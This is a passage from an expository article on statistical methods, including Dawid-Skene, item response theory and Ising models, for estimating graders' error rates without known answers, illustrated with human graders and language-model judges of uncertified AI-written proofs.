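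The EM algorithm corrects this gradually. After the first E-step, a man whom only reader 3 called positive has about a 10% probability of thickening, so he counts as a tenth of a miss for reader 1. The next M-step raises reader 1's estimated miss rate from 14.5% to 17.4%. The final estimated miss rates are 23.5% for reader 1, 35.6% for reader 2 and 25.1% for reader 3. The estimated number of men with thickening rises from 76 to about 91.

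Reader 2 also gave false alarms on 3.5% of healthy men, about three times as often as the others. This is why a "yes" from reader 2 alone is such weak evidence in the table. Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may have been using different criteria, and that the same results could arise if readers 1 and 3 made the same mistakes.

### Why the method needs three graders

With three graders and two categories, the model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the frequency of one category. (The frequency of the other is whatever remains.) The data consist of the eight rows in the X-ray table, but the shares in those rows must add up to 1, so they provide only seven independent numbers. Walter and Irwig set out the general count for a single group of items:

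| Graders | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two graders aren't enough even if each is equally accurate on both categories. In the example, graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of manuscripts. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or 84.6% each, or one could be perfect and the other right 74% of the time. More categories don't help. With three categories, two graders provide 8 numbers for 14 unknowns, whereas three graders provide 26 numbers for 20 unknowns.

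A fourth grader leaves six degrees of freedom, which an analyst can use to test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig recommended three to five observers. They wanted to avoid larger groups partly because of the computing time, which is no longer much of an obstacle.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution. If grader 3 tossed a coin, b₃ would be 0, and the formula for b₁² would become 0.48 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A third grader who guesses therefore doesn't help the journal estimate the other two graders' error rates.

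Walter and Irwig also suggest using independent repeats by the same observer in place of extra observers. But a person who misjudges a manuscript because of a habit will probably misjudge it again, so the repeats won't be independent. Estimates from the model would then overstate the accuracy of a person who makes the same errors consistently.

### Two graders and two populations

A journal with two graders instead of three can still estimate their error rates by having both grade two piles of manuscripts. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out the method for medical tests. Applying two tests to two populations gives three independent numbers from each population, or six in total. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and the proportion of people with the disease in each population.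 The two proportions must differ, because otherwise the second population adds no new information.

Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Hui and Walter used the model to estimate that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test missed 3.1%. They checked these two miss rates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by a bacterial culture. In that group, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%, close to the estimates.

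The check is less independent than it looks, because the 362 patients came from the same published study as the sanatorium data. It also provides no information about false alarms. Hui and Walter write that it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine tests are both skin tests, so something unusual about a person's skin could make both wrong.

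The mirror-image problem arises here too. Hui and Walter exclude the reversed solution by requiring that the standard test's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1, a condition any useful test should meet.

For the journal, the two piles could be the uncertified AI manuscripts and ordinary submissions from established mathematicians. The proportions of sound work would presumably differ. The method's weak point is that it assumes each grader has the same error rates in both piles. If the AI manuscripts are longer or have gaps that are harder to spot, a grader will miss more flaws in that pile, and the estimates will be wrong for both.

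Another solution is to use some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to just two language models, which classified how programmers had used AI. It took its starting values from 400 human labels and built in an expectation that the language models would usually be right. With two graders, many different solutions fit the verdicts equally well, so the final estimates must depend a good deal on these labels and that expectation.

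### Graders who guess and items that are hard

Several later models also assume an unobserved correct answer but describe graders differently. In the 1980s the anthropologist Kimball Romney and his colleagues developed *cultural consensus theory* to study a community's beliefs, such as which illnesses its members consider contagious. The theory assumes that each person either knows the community's answer to a question or guesses. If guesses on yes-or-no questions are equally likely to be yes or no, the probability of knowing the answer equals b. Grader 1, for example, would know the answer to 80% of the questions and guess the other 20%, getting half of those right, for a total of 90% correct.

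The theory also includes a check on whether a single answer key exists. If two subgroups hold different beliefs, people agree with others in their subgroup more than one answer key can explain. But the key it recovers is what the group believes, which may be false, so among astrologers the most "competent" person would be the one who knows astrology best.

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, deals with careless annotators in a similar way. In its model, each annotator either gives the correct label or ignores the item and picks a label according to personal habit. Someone who pays attention to 70% of manuscripts and clicks "valid" on the rest will be right about every valid manuscript and 70% of the flawed ones. On a five-point scale, MACE needs only five numbers for each annotator, whereas a Dawid-Skene table has 20 independent error rates. However, if a conscientious grader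 always gives a 4 to work that deserves a 5, MACE can only model this systematic error as carelessness.

Neither model allows for the fact that some items are harder than others. GLAD, introduced by Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, does this with one number for each grader's ability and another for each item's easiness:

probability of a correct label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

Under GLAD, a grader with an ability of 2 has a 95% chance of being right about an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only a 62% chance if the easiness is 0.25. For a grader with an ability of 1, the figures are 82% and 56%. A mistake on a hard item therefore counts less against a grader than a mistake on an easy one. However, easiness can't be negative, so every grader has a 50% chance of being right about the hardest possible item. The model therefore can't represent a deceptive proof that most competent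 graders misjudge.

### Discrimination and severity

When grades have an order, such as marks from 1 to 5, graders may differ in their standards as well as their skill. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, studied this problem in data from V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate aspects of democracy. For one question, experts rate how free a country was from political killings in each year since 1900, on a scale from 1 to 5. An expert on a violent country may call killings "occasional" when other experts would call the same number "frequent".

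*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, separates standards from skill. A common version of the model is:

probability of giving at least grade k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(discrimination × quality − threshold for k))

Quality is a single unobserved number for each item. The thresholds represent severity, because a severe grader needs more quality before awarding a 4. The discrimination parameter represents how sharply the grades respond to quality. Suppose a grader has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 1 for a grade of 4. An item of quality 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and an item of quality 0 has a 27% chance. For a grader with a discrimination of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25, the chances are 56% and 44%, so the grade says much less about the item. (Thurstonian models apply a similar idea to graders who rank items.)

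This discrimination parameter measures how closely a grader's grades follow a quality that the model infers from the whole group, whereas the numerator of the CWS ratio measures how widely the grader's average grades vary between items, for whatever reason. The variance of a grader's grades has three parts: one that follows the shared quality, one that comes from stable personal tastes, and random error. In a bell-curve version of the model, such as the one Marquardt and Pemstein use, the discrimination parameter is the square root of the ratio of the first part to the sum of the other two.

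| Grader | Shared quality | Personal taste | Random error | Expected CWS numerator | Expected CWS ratio | Discrimination parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.22 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |

With two grades per item, the CWS ratio does not distinguish P from Q, because it counts stable personal taste as discrimination. The group model treats that taste as noise. A model that weights graders by the square of the parameter, as many do, would give P six times as much weight as Q. Grader L's parameter would be near zero in a group that graded by correctness, but among the highest in a group that mostly rewarded length, because the inferred quality would then be length.

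Marquardt and Pemstein require the discrimination parameter to be positive, which rules out the mirror-image solution. One expert on Russia rated the Stalin era as the period when the country was freest from political killings. Models with a discrimination parameter give such an expert a value close to zero, so the expert has little influence on the result. In Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations, when experts differed in reliability and standards, models that allowed for both came closer to the true values than simple averages did. The two methods performed about equally well when the experts did not differ.

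The approach assumes that the average expert is unbiased once differences in standards have been removed. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model may treat a systematic error as a random one. An expert who was right about Stalinist Russia when everybody else was wrong would have received the same low weight.

### Small sets of items

The three rates of agreement in the opening example were exact, but a real journal has to estimate them from a limited number of manuscripts. With 100 manuscripts, the standard error of each rate is about 5 percentage points. If graders 2 and 3 agreed on 61% instead of 56%, b₂b₃ would be 0.22 and grader 1's estimated accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. If they agreed on 52%, the estimate would be 119%. About one time in eight, they would agree on 50 or fewer of the 100 manuscripts, and the formula would give no estimate.

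Most of this trouble comes from the weak grader, whose low accuracy makes the denominator small. If all three graders were right 90% of the time, each pair would agree on 82% of manuscripts, and errors of a few points would matter far less. The method is therefore least reliable for groups with weak graders, where it is most needed.

*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that a version of the triplet method recovers the accuracies of three independent sources if the category frequencies are known. Its upper bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many items. The actual error may shrink faster.

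Even a large data set can contain little information about a rare category. In the X-ray study, the estimate of reader 1's miss rate had a standard error of 11.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 45%. The readers examined 1,692 men, but only about 91 of them had thickening, and nobody knew which ones. Testing reader 1 on 14 men known to have it would have given an equally precise estimate. A journal that can establish the answers for even a few flawed manuscripts should therefore do so.

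More categories also leave less data for estimating each error rate. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which meant estimating 60 error rates. Walter and Irwig expected such estimates to be very unstable except in very large samples. Dawid and Skene had checked the stability of their estimates by leaving out some of the anaesthetists and patients.

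*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) examined the same problem with language models as graders. It compared several ways of combining the marks that five model judges gave to summaries, chatbot replies and translations. On a five-point scale, a Dawid-Skene table has 25 cells for each judge, or 125 for the group. With 50 items, each judge has an average of two marks per cell, and 86% of the cells contain fewer than five. Ahn's own method, also called AGORA, is an item response model with one discrimination parameter and four thresholds per judge, or 25 parameters in total. It also pulls a judge's discrimination towards zero unless the data support a higher value.

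The table gives the rank correlation between the combined marks and human ratings. The figures for 50 items are averages over 50 random subsets.

| Task | Items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Chatbot replies | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Chatbot replies | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
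| Translations | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

With the full sets, the Dawid-Skene model did better than the plain average on all three tasks. With 50 items, it lost most of its advantage on summaries and fell slightly behind on translations. Ahn also tried 30 random groups of five judges. For these groups, with 50 items, the Dawid-Skene model did worse than the plain average on all three tasks, while AGORA matched or slightly beat the plain average.

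The number of error rates may not be the only problem. Ahn's Dawid-Skene program treated the marks as unordered categories, so it ignored that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Ahn took the program from a software library by Toloka, a company that supplies labelled data, and stopped it after ten rounds. That may be too few, because the algorithm's inventors called it slow. A repeat of the comparison by someone who had not designed one of the competing methods would be useful.

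The differences are also small in practice. Under bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.529 means the combined marks put two summaries in the same order as the human ratings 68.4% of the time, and a correlation of 0.550 raises this to 69.2%. On 50 summaries, dropping each item's highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest gave a correlation of 0.545, nearly as high as AGORA's.

With 50 manuscripts, the journal would probably do best to ask for only two categories, so that each grader has only two error rates to estimate. It could also gather more verdicts without asking every grader to read every manuscript. According to the manual for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, the Dawid-Skene model extends fairly easily to graders who have each judged different items. But the graders' assignments must overlap enough to allow comparison, and the estimated miss rate for a grader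 who has read only five flawed manuscripts will still be very uncertain.

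## How well agreement tracks accuracy, and what shared mistakes do to the estimates

Calculating a grader's accuracy from agreement works only if the graders' mistakes are mostly unrelated. Researchers have checked the results against known answers, which they kept out of the calculation. In the golf experiment, closeness to the group's average matched accuracy better than the CWS ratio did, but only 12 golfers took part. Two larger studies tested the idea on students, doctors and forecasters.

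### Ranking holidays and football teams

In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked 70 undergraduates to put eight lists in order. Six had ten items and a known order, such as American holidays by date. The other two were predictions of how the 32 teams in the National Football League would finish the 2010 season and in what order 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*. The students rated their knowledge of each subject from 1 to 5 beforehand and their confidence in each answer afterwards.

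Lee and colleagues inferred each student's expertise with a Thurstonian model. It gives each item a position on a line, the same for all students. A student has a noisy impression of each position, drawn from a bell curve centred on it, and ranks the items by these impressions. The standard deviation of the bell curves differs between students, and a larger one means less precise knowledge. If two holidays are 1 unit apart, a student with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts them in the right order 92% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 2 does so 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated the positions and the standard deviations together from the students' rankings.

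The table shows how closely each measure of expertise matched accuracy, which Lee and colleagues calculated from the number of pairs each student put in the wrong order. A positive correlation means that students who appeared more expert tended to make fewer errors.

| List | Inferred precision | Self-rating before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Holidays | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
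| Countries by area | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Constitutional amendments | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| US cities by population | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Football teams | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| World cities by population | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| *Survivor* contestants | 0.40 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The inferred precision did better than both self-ratings on every list. Sorting it into five levels, the number the self-ratings had, barely changed the correlations, which suggests that little of its advantage came from being a continuous number. The self-ratings had little chance of working for *Survivor* because all but one student chose the lowest level.

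It isn't clear why the method did so much worse on world cities than on countries. Students found both lists hard, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

The inferred precision shows which students are better, but not how many errors they make, because the same value corresponds to different numbers of errors on different lists. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring discrimination and consistency when the absolute level of accuracy matters, but the CWS ratio doesn't provide that either. They also warn that their method is unlikely to work if most people share a false belief, or if a question has several justified answers.

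### Similarity to other people's decisions

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used a simpler measure for yes-or-no decisions. They calculated how often a person made the same decision as each other person in the group, then averaged these percentages. If mistakes are independent, the expected difference between two people in a group of N is:

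difference in average agreement = difference in accuracy × (N − 2) ÷ (N − 1) × (2 × average accuracy of everyone else − 1)

In the earlier example, graders 1, 2 and 3 were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Grader 1 agrees with the others on 66% of manuscripts on average and grader 2 on 65%, a difference of 0.10 × ½ × 0.2 = 0.01. In a group of 20 where everyone else is right 80% of the time, the same difference in accuracy would make their average agreement differ by almost 6 percentage points.

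The last factor in the formula is positive only if the other graders are right more than half the time on average. If they are usually wrong, the better grader agrees with them less often.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the measure on four existing data sets. For the medical data, they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages correct for patients with and without cancer.

| Decision | People | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
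|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

They also selected the people with the highest agreement on some cases and tested them on others. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out people who performed better than average.

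The correlation may be lower for mammograms partly because cancer was rare. Only 27 of the 155 women had it, so agreement depended mostly on decisions about healthy women, whereas the cancers counted for half of the balanced accuracy. A journal would face the same problem if one manuscript in ten were flawed. Suppose most graders are right 80% of the time on both sound and flawed manuscripts. They agree with one another on 68% of manuscripts, but a grader who calls everything valid agrees with them on 74%. If the journal selected the grader with the highest agreement, it would get the one with the highest overall accuracy, 90%, but that grader would miss every flaw. The Dawid-Skene model avoids this particular problem by estimating error rates separately for sound and flawed work.

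In all four data sets, people who performed well made similar decisions, while poor performers differed both from one another and from the good performers. Agreement is a useful guide to accuracy when there are many different ways to be wrong, but it is misleading when several people make the same mistake.

Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups in which people's decisions were correlated because everyone partly followed an opinion leader. Agreement still tracked accuracy in nearly all of these simulations, though less closely. But everyone followed the leader to the same degree, and the researchers warn that the relationship can break down if some subgroups are more closely correlated than others, even when average accuracy is above one half.

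### Two graders who share a shortcut

Suppose the journal has a large pile of manuscripts, half good and half bad. Grader 1 judges 90% of them correctly. Graders 2 and 3 each judge 70% correctly, but both rely heavily on how polished the writing is. Each grader is as accurate on good manuscripts as on bad ones, and grader 1's mistakes are unrelated to those of the other two.

If the mistakes of graders 2 and 3 were also unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of manuscripts. Because of the shortcut, they agree on 85%. They are both wrong about 22.5% of manuscripts, compared with the 9% expected by chance.

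Grader 1 agrees with each of them on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Using b = 2 × accuracy − 1 as before, and wrongly assuming independence, the journal would calculate:

b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

b₂b₃ = 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70

b₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 0.70 = 0.146

b₂² = b₃² = 0.32 × 0.70 ÷ 0.32 = 0.70

So b₁ appears to be 0.38 (69% accuracy), while b₂ and b₃ appear to be 0.84 (92% accuracy), which ranks the best grader last.

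The error arises because the formula treats the whole 0.70 as evidence of accuracy. The true product of b₂ and b₃ is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the other 0.54 comes from the shared mistakes.

A much weaker link between the two graders would already distort the estimates:

| Agreement between graders 2 and 3 | Correlation between their mistakes | Estimated accuracy of grader 1 | Estimated accuracy of graders 2 and 3 |
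|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 62% | 0.10 | 83% | 74% |
| 66% | 0.19 | 78% | 78% |
| 75% | 0.40 | 73% | 85% |
| 85% | 0.64 | 69% | 92% |

Grader 1 is no longer ranked first once the other two graders agree with each other more often than with grader 1. In this example, that happens when the correlation between the other two graders' mistakes reaches about 0.2.

The journal can't detect the problem from these three graders' verdicts. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, all three agree on about 585. Grader 1 disagrees with the other two on 265, and graders 2 and 3 each disagree with the other two on 75. Three graders with independent mistakes and accuracies of 69%, 92% and 92% would produce the same numbers. With three graders, estimating the error rates uses up all the independent numbers in the data, so none are left to test whether the graders' mistakes are independent. Grading more manuscripts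 would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

The verdicts on individual manuscripts also get worse. When grader 1 disagrees with the other two, the model gives a 98% probability that the other two are right, but grader 1 is right about 76% of the time. Overall, the model's verdicts are correct for 76% of manuscripts, not the 95% implied by the model, and grader 1's verdicts alone would have been more accurate.

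### What more graders add

A fourth grader provides a partial check. Suppose grader 4 is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to anyone else's. Grader 4 then agrees with grader 1 on 74% of manuscripts and with graders 2 and 3 on 62% each. If all four graders' mistakes were independent, these three products would be equal, because each contains all four b values:

b₁b₂ × b₃b₄ = b₁b₃ × b₂b₄ = b₁b₄ × b₂b₃

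The observed values are 0.077, 0.077 and 0.336. The journal now knows that some of the graders share mistakes, but not which ones:

| Graders who share mistakes | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 and 4 | 69% | 92% | 92% | 64% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of the four verdicts. If a fifth unrelated grader joined, the second explanation would require graders 1, 4 and 5 to share mistakes. This may be hard to believe about three people who have never met, but we can't rule it out from the verdicts alone.

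Medical statisticians ran into this problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests without a gold standard. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, note that new tests are often developed because the best available one is inadequate. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derives explicit formulas for three tests, showing how the model turns associations between test results into estimates of error rates. It finds the estimates reasonable when conditional independence holds, but says they "clearly have no basis when it fails".

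An obvious repair is to add the dependence to the model. Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* describes two well-known ways to do this. One adds a random effect that follows a bell curve, which can represent a patient who is unusually hard for every test. The other treats the patients as a mixture of different types. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang's *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables* allows tests based on different biological phenomena to measure different unobserved quantities, each related to the disease. For the journal, those quantities could be logical soundness and polish, but the analyst would have to decide which graders respond to which.

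Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined models with different kinds of dependence. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, they showed that the estimated error rates vary with the kind the analyst assumes, and that the analyst can hardly ever tell from the data which is right. The two explanations for the four graders are a simple example.

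*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated dependence caused by a patient characteristic that affected more than one test. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even for moderate effects, and adding a term for it worked well when there was bias. This fits the earlier table, where a correlation of 0.10 between two graders' mistakes moved the estimates by 4 to 7 points. However, a journal doesn't know how strong the correlation is.

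Albert and Dodd later proposed using the gold standard for some patients. According to the same summary, doing so for even a small percentage made the estimates insensitive to the assumed kind of dependence. This is probably the most useful of the repairs, but it requires some known answers, which should come from the same kind of work as the rest. If the journal can establish answers only for short proofs, it will learn little about a shortcut that graders use on long ones.

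When known answers are hard to get, the journal can choose the manuscripts that best distinguish shared mistakes from independent ones. With the original three graders, these are the manuscripts on which grader 1 disagrees with the other two. Grader 1 should be right on about four out of five of them if graders 2 and 3 share a shortcut, but almost never if the graders' mistakes are independent. Checking five of these manuscripts would therefore nearly settle the question. The journal shouldn't use those five to estimate anyone's overall accuracy, though, because it chose them for being unusual.

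### A skilled minority

People can make the same mistakes without sharing a teacher or a method, because some problems fool most non-experts. Suppose eight novices and two experts grade a pile of manuscripts, of which 80% are ordinary and 20% contain a deceptive argument. The experts are right 90% of the time on both kinds. The novices are right 90% of the time on the ordinary manuscripts but only 20% of the time on the deceptive ones, so their overall accuracy is 76%.

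Each novice agrees with the other nine graders on 77% of manuscripts on average, and each expert on 72%. Selecting by agreement would therefore favour the novices, even though the group's average accuracy is 79%. An average accuracy above one half isn't sufficient here because the novices' mistakes are concentrated on the same manuscripts. In a group of ten, the experts would have higher average agreement than the novices only if there were at least five experts.

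Kurvers and colleagues found signs of this problem in their data. People who agreed more with others were more accurate on cases where the majority was right, but not on cases where the majority was wrong. So the method selected people who were good overall, but did not find the ones who could solve the cases that misled the majority.

A possible remedy for such cases is a method by Prelec and colleagues that picks out answers that are more popular than people predict. Graders would have to predict other people's verdicts as well as give their own. An expert who has spotted a deceptive argument may expect most people to miss it, so the minority verdict can be more common than predicted. The predictions add information that the verdicts alone don't contain, but the method depends on the experts knowing that their view is unusual.

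### Rules that press graders to agree

An organization can also create shared mistakes by trying to make its graders consistent. Suppose a journal has three graders who are each right 80% of the time, independently, on good and bad manuscripts alike. Each pair agrees on 68% of manuscripts. The journal then asks graders 1 and 2 to discuss their disagreements, and in half of these one of them, chosen by a coin toss, gives way. Their agreement rises to 84%, but their accuracy stays at 80%, because the one who gives way is as likely to be right as wrong.

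The three-grader formula would now estimate accuracy at 91% for graders 1 and 2 and 72% for grader 3. Grader 3's estimate would be lower than before because grader 3 missed a meeting.

If the better argument usually wins, discussion among graders would improve accuracy. It would also raise agreement, so the journal can't tell from the rise in agreement whether the discussion helped. The journal should save the graders' verdicts from before the discussion and use those to estimate error rates.

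A detailed marking guide can have a similar effect without any discussion. If it requires graders to reject every proof that relies on an unpublished result, they will agree about such proofs whether or not the rule is sensible. Paying graders for matching the majority would be worse, because a grader who notices a rare flaw would have a reason not to report it.

Kurvers and colleagues mention Einhorn's distinction between agreement on a decision and agreement on which information matters and how to weigh it. Asking graders for their reasons could help the journal see whether they agree for the same reasons, but not whether those reasons are good.

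### Ten verdicts from one language model

Asking one language model for ten verdicts is much cheaper than hiring ten graders, but the repeats can stand in for extra graders only if they are independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how independent such repeats are. Seven fairly small models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, making 52,500 verdicts. Human labels were the gold standard.

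Zhang and Martinez calculated the intraclass correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that it measured only how much the language model's verdicts varied between answers that deserved the same verdict. A high value therefore means that the language model keeps making the same mistakes on the same items. For N repeats and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information is:

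effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

On the 150 items where about half the answers were correct, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective number of independent verdicts cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Even for the language model with the lowest correlation under the standard prompt, that number would stay below 2.

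A latent-class model that treats the repeats as independent can greatly underestimate error rates. If a language model accepts 30% of wrong answers and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts a given wrong answer all ten times is about six in a million. When many answers receive ten identical verdicts, the latent-class model therefore estimates that the language model rarely makes mistakes. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings, covering each combination of language model, prompt and two sets of items. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers contained the true value.

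They proposed a *beta-binomial* model instead. It assumes that a language model's probability of accepting an answer varies between items, following a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 whose average depends on whether the answer is correct. This adds one parameter, ρ, and raises the number of repeats needed from three to five. With this model, the intervals for accepting wrong answers contained the true value in 90% of the settings with balanced items. However, they were about 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the model that assumes independence. The wide intervals represent the uncertainty more accurately, but an estimate that could mean an error rate of 10% or 60% does little to help someone choose a grader.

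The beta-binomial model also remained biased when the repeats were highly correlated. In simulations with two error rates that added up to 25 percentage points, it underestimated the total by about 2 points when ρ was 0.5 and by 19 when ρ was 0.9. Under the standard prompt, six of the seven language models had a ρ above 0.7 on the balanced items.

The method also requires the language model to accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. This condition failed in seven settings, all with harder items and a prompt that left out the reference answer. A journal with uncertified proofs is in much the same position, since it has no reference answer to put in the prompt. Larger language models may do better, but the study didn't test them.

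Revealing the correct answers for 10% of the items made the estimated share of correct answers much more accurate, reducing its average error from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where the condition held. But it did not improve the ranking of individual items. If a language model gives the same ten verdicts to a good and a bad manuscript, knowing the correct answers for other manuscripts doesn't help to tell them apart.

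### Mistakes that different language models share

Using several language models may not solve the problem, because they may have similar training data and designs, and a journal would probably give them all the same prompt. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that this makes conditional independence implausible. They modelled the dependence with an *Ising model*, which physicists originally developed for magnets. For each pair of judges, the model has a number for how much more or less likely they are to both say "yes" about the same item. These numbers can be the same whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", or they can differ between the two.

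They tested it with six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct. The table gives the accuracy of the combined verdicts.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
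| Ising model, same links for both categories | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different links for each category | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The Ising model, which allows for dependence between judges with links that differ, was 7 or 8 points more accurate than the weighted vote, and it was fitted without any correct answers. This is indirect evidence that the six judges' mistakes were related. But the comparison covers only the combined verdicts, so it doesn't show that the model would rank the individual judges correctly.

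The extra links also require more judges and more data. With six judges, the version with different links has 43 unknowns, compared with 13 under independence, and the judges provide enough independent numbers (63) to estimate them. With three judges, it would have 13 unknowns and only seven numbers, so a journal with three graders can't use the method. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their models to between 1,000 and 3,000 items, far more than most journals could ask people to grade twice.

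They also constructed an example with three judges in which assuming independence gives one category a 97% probability, while the correct calculation gives it 4%. The independent model uses each judge's true error rates but still gets the answer wrong, because it doesn't account for the observed combination of votes being extremely rare in that category. The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common, since the numbers are invented and two of the three judges are wrong more often than right.

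Adding more judges doesn't necessarily remove the error caused by shared mistakes, even if each judge is right more often than wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a case in which judges tend to lean the same way on one category of item, usually towards the right answer but sometimes towards the wrong one. If half of the items belong to that category and the judges lean the wrong way on a fifth of those, a method that assumes the judges' errors are independent will still be wrong on about 10% of all items, however many judges vote.

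*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared mistakes can escape notice. The researchers asked three language models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether passages from company accounts satisfied particular accounting rules. All three gave the same label to 55.8% of about 20,000 pairs of passages and rules. The researchers accepted those labels and had people examine only the rest.

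On the pairs that people examined, majority vote had a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms) of about 67%, compared with 71% for the best single language model. A classifier trained on the human labels, which could also read the text, scored 82%. Majority vote would probably do better on the whole collection, because these are the pairs on which the language models disagreed. The human labels were also uncertain. On a sample of 161 pairs labelled by all three analysts, any two analysts agreed only 66% of the time on average.

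No one measured the error rate for the 11,161 pairs on which all three language models agreed. If the models were all wrong on 5% of these pairs, the data set would contain about 560 false labels that the human review could not have caught. Having people check a random sample of the unanimous pairs would have given an estimate. If they had found no errors in 300 pairs, the researchers could have been fairly confident that the rate was below 1%.

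## Selecting and weighting graders of AI outputs

Checking a sample of unanimous verdicts, as the accounting researchers could have done, reveals errors that agreement alone can't. The other measures can cover each other's weaknesses in a similar way. A journal choosing among twenty applicants could combine them as follows:

1. Fix the attribute that the grades should measure.
2. Hide repeated items in each applicant's workload, at least two weeks apart.
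3. Compute each applicant's CWS ratio.
4. Fit a latent-class model to the verdicts of all the applicants.
5. Add *seeded items*, which have a known answer or a planted error, and hide them among the others.
6. Decide whom to exclude, whom to train and how much weight to give the rest.

Job applicants won't read sixty 100-page proofs, so the test items would have to be extracts of a few pages. Such a test can't measure whether an applicant would notice that page 90 contradicts page 12.

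### Fixing the attribute

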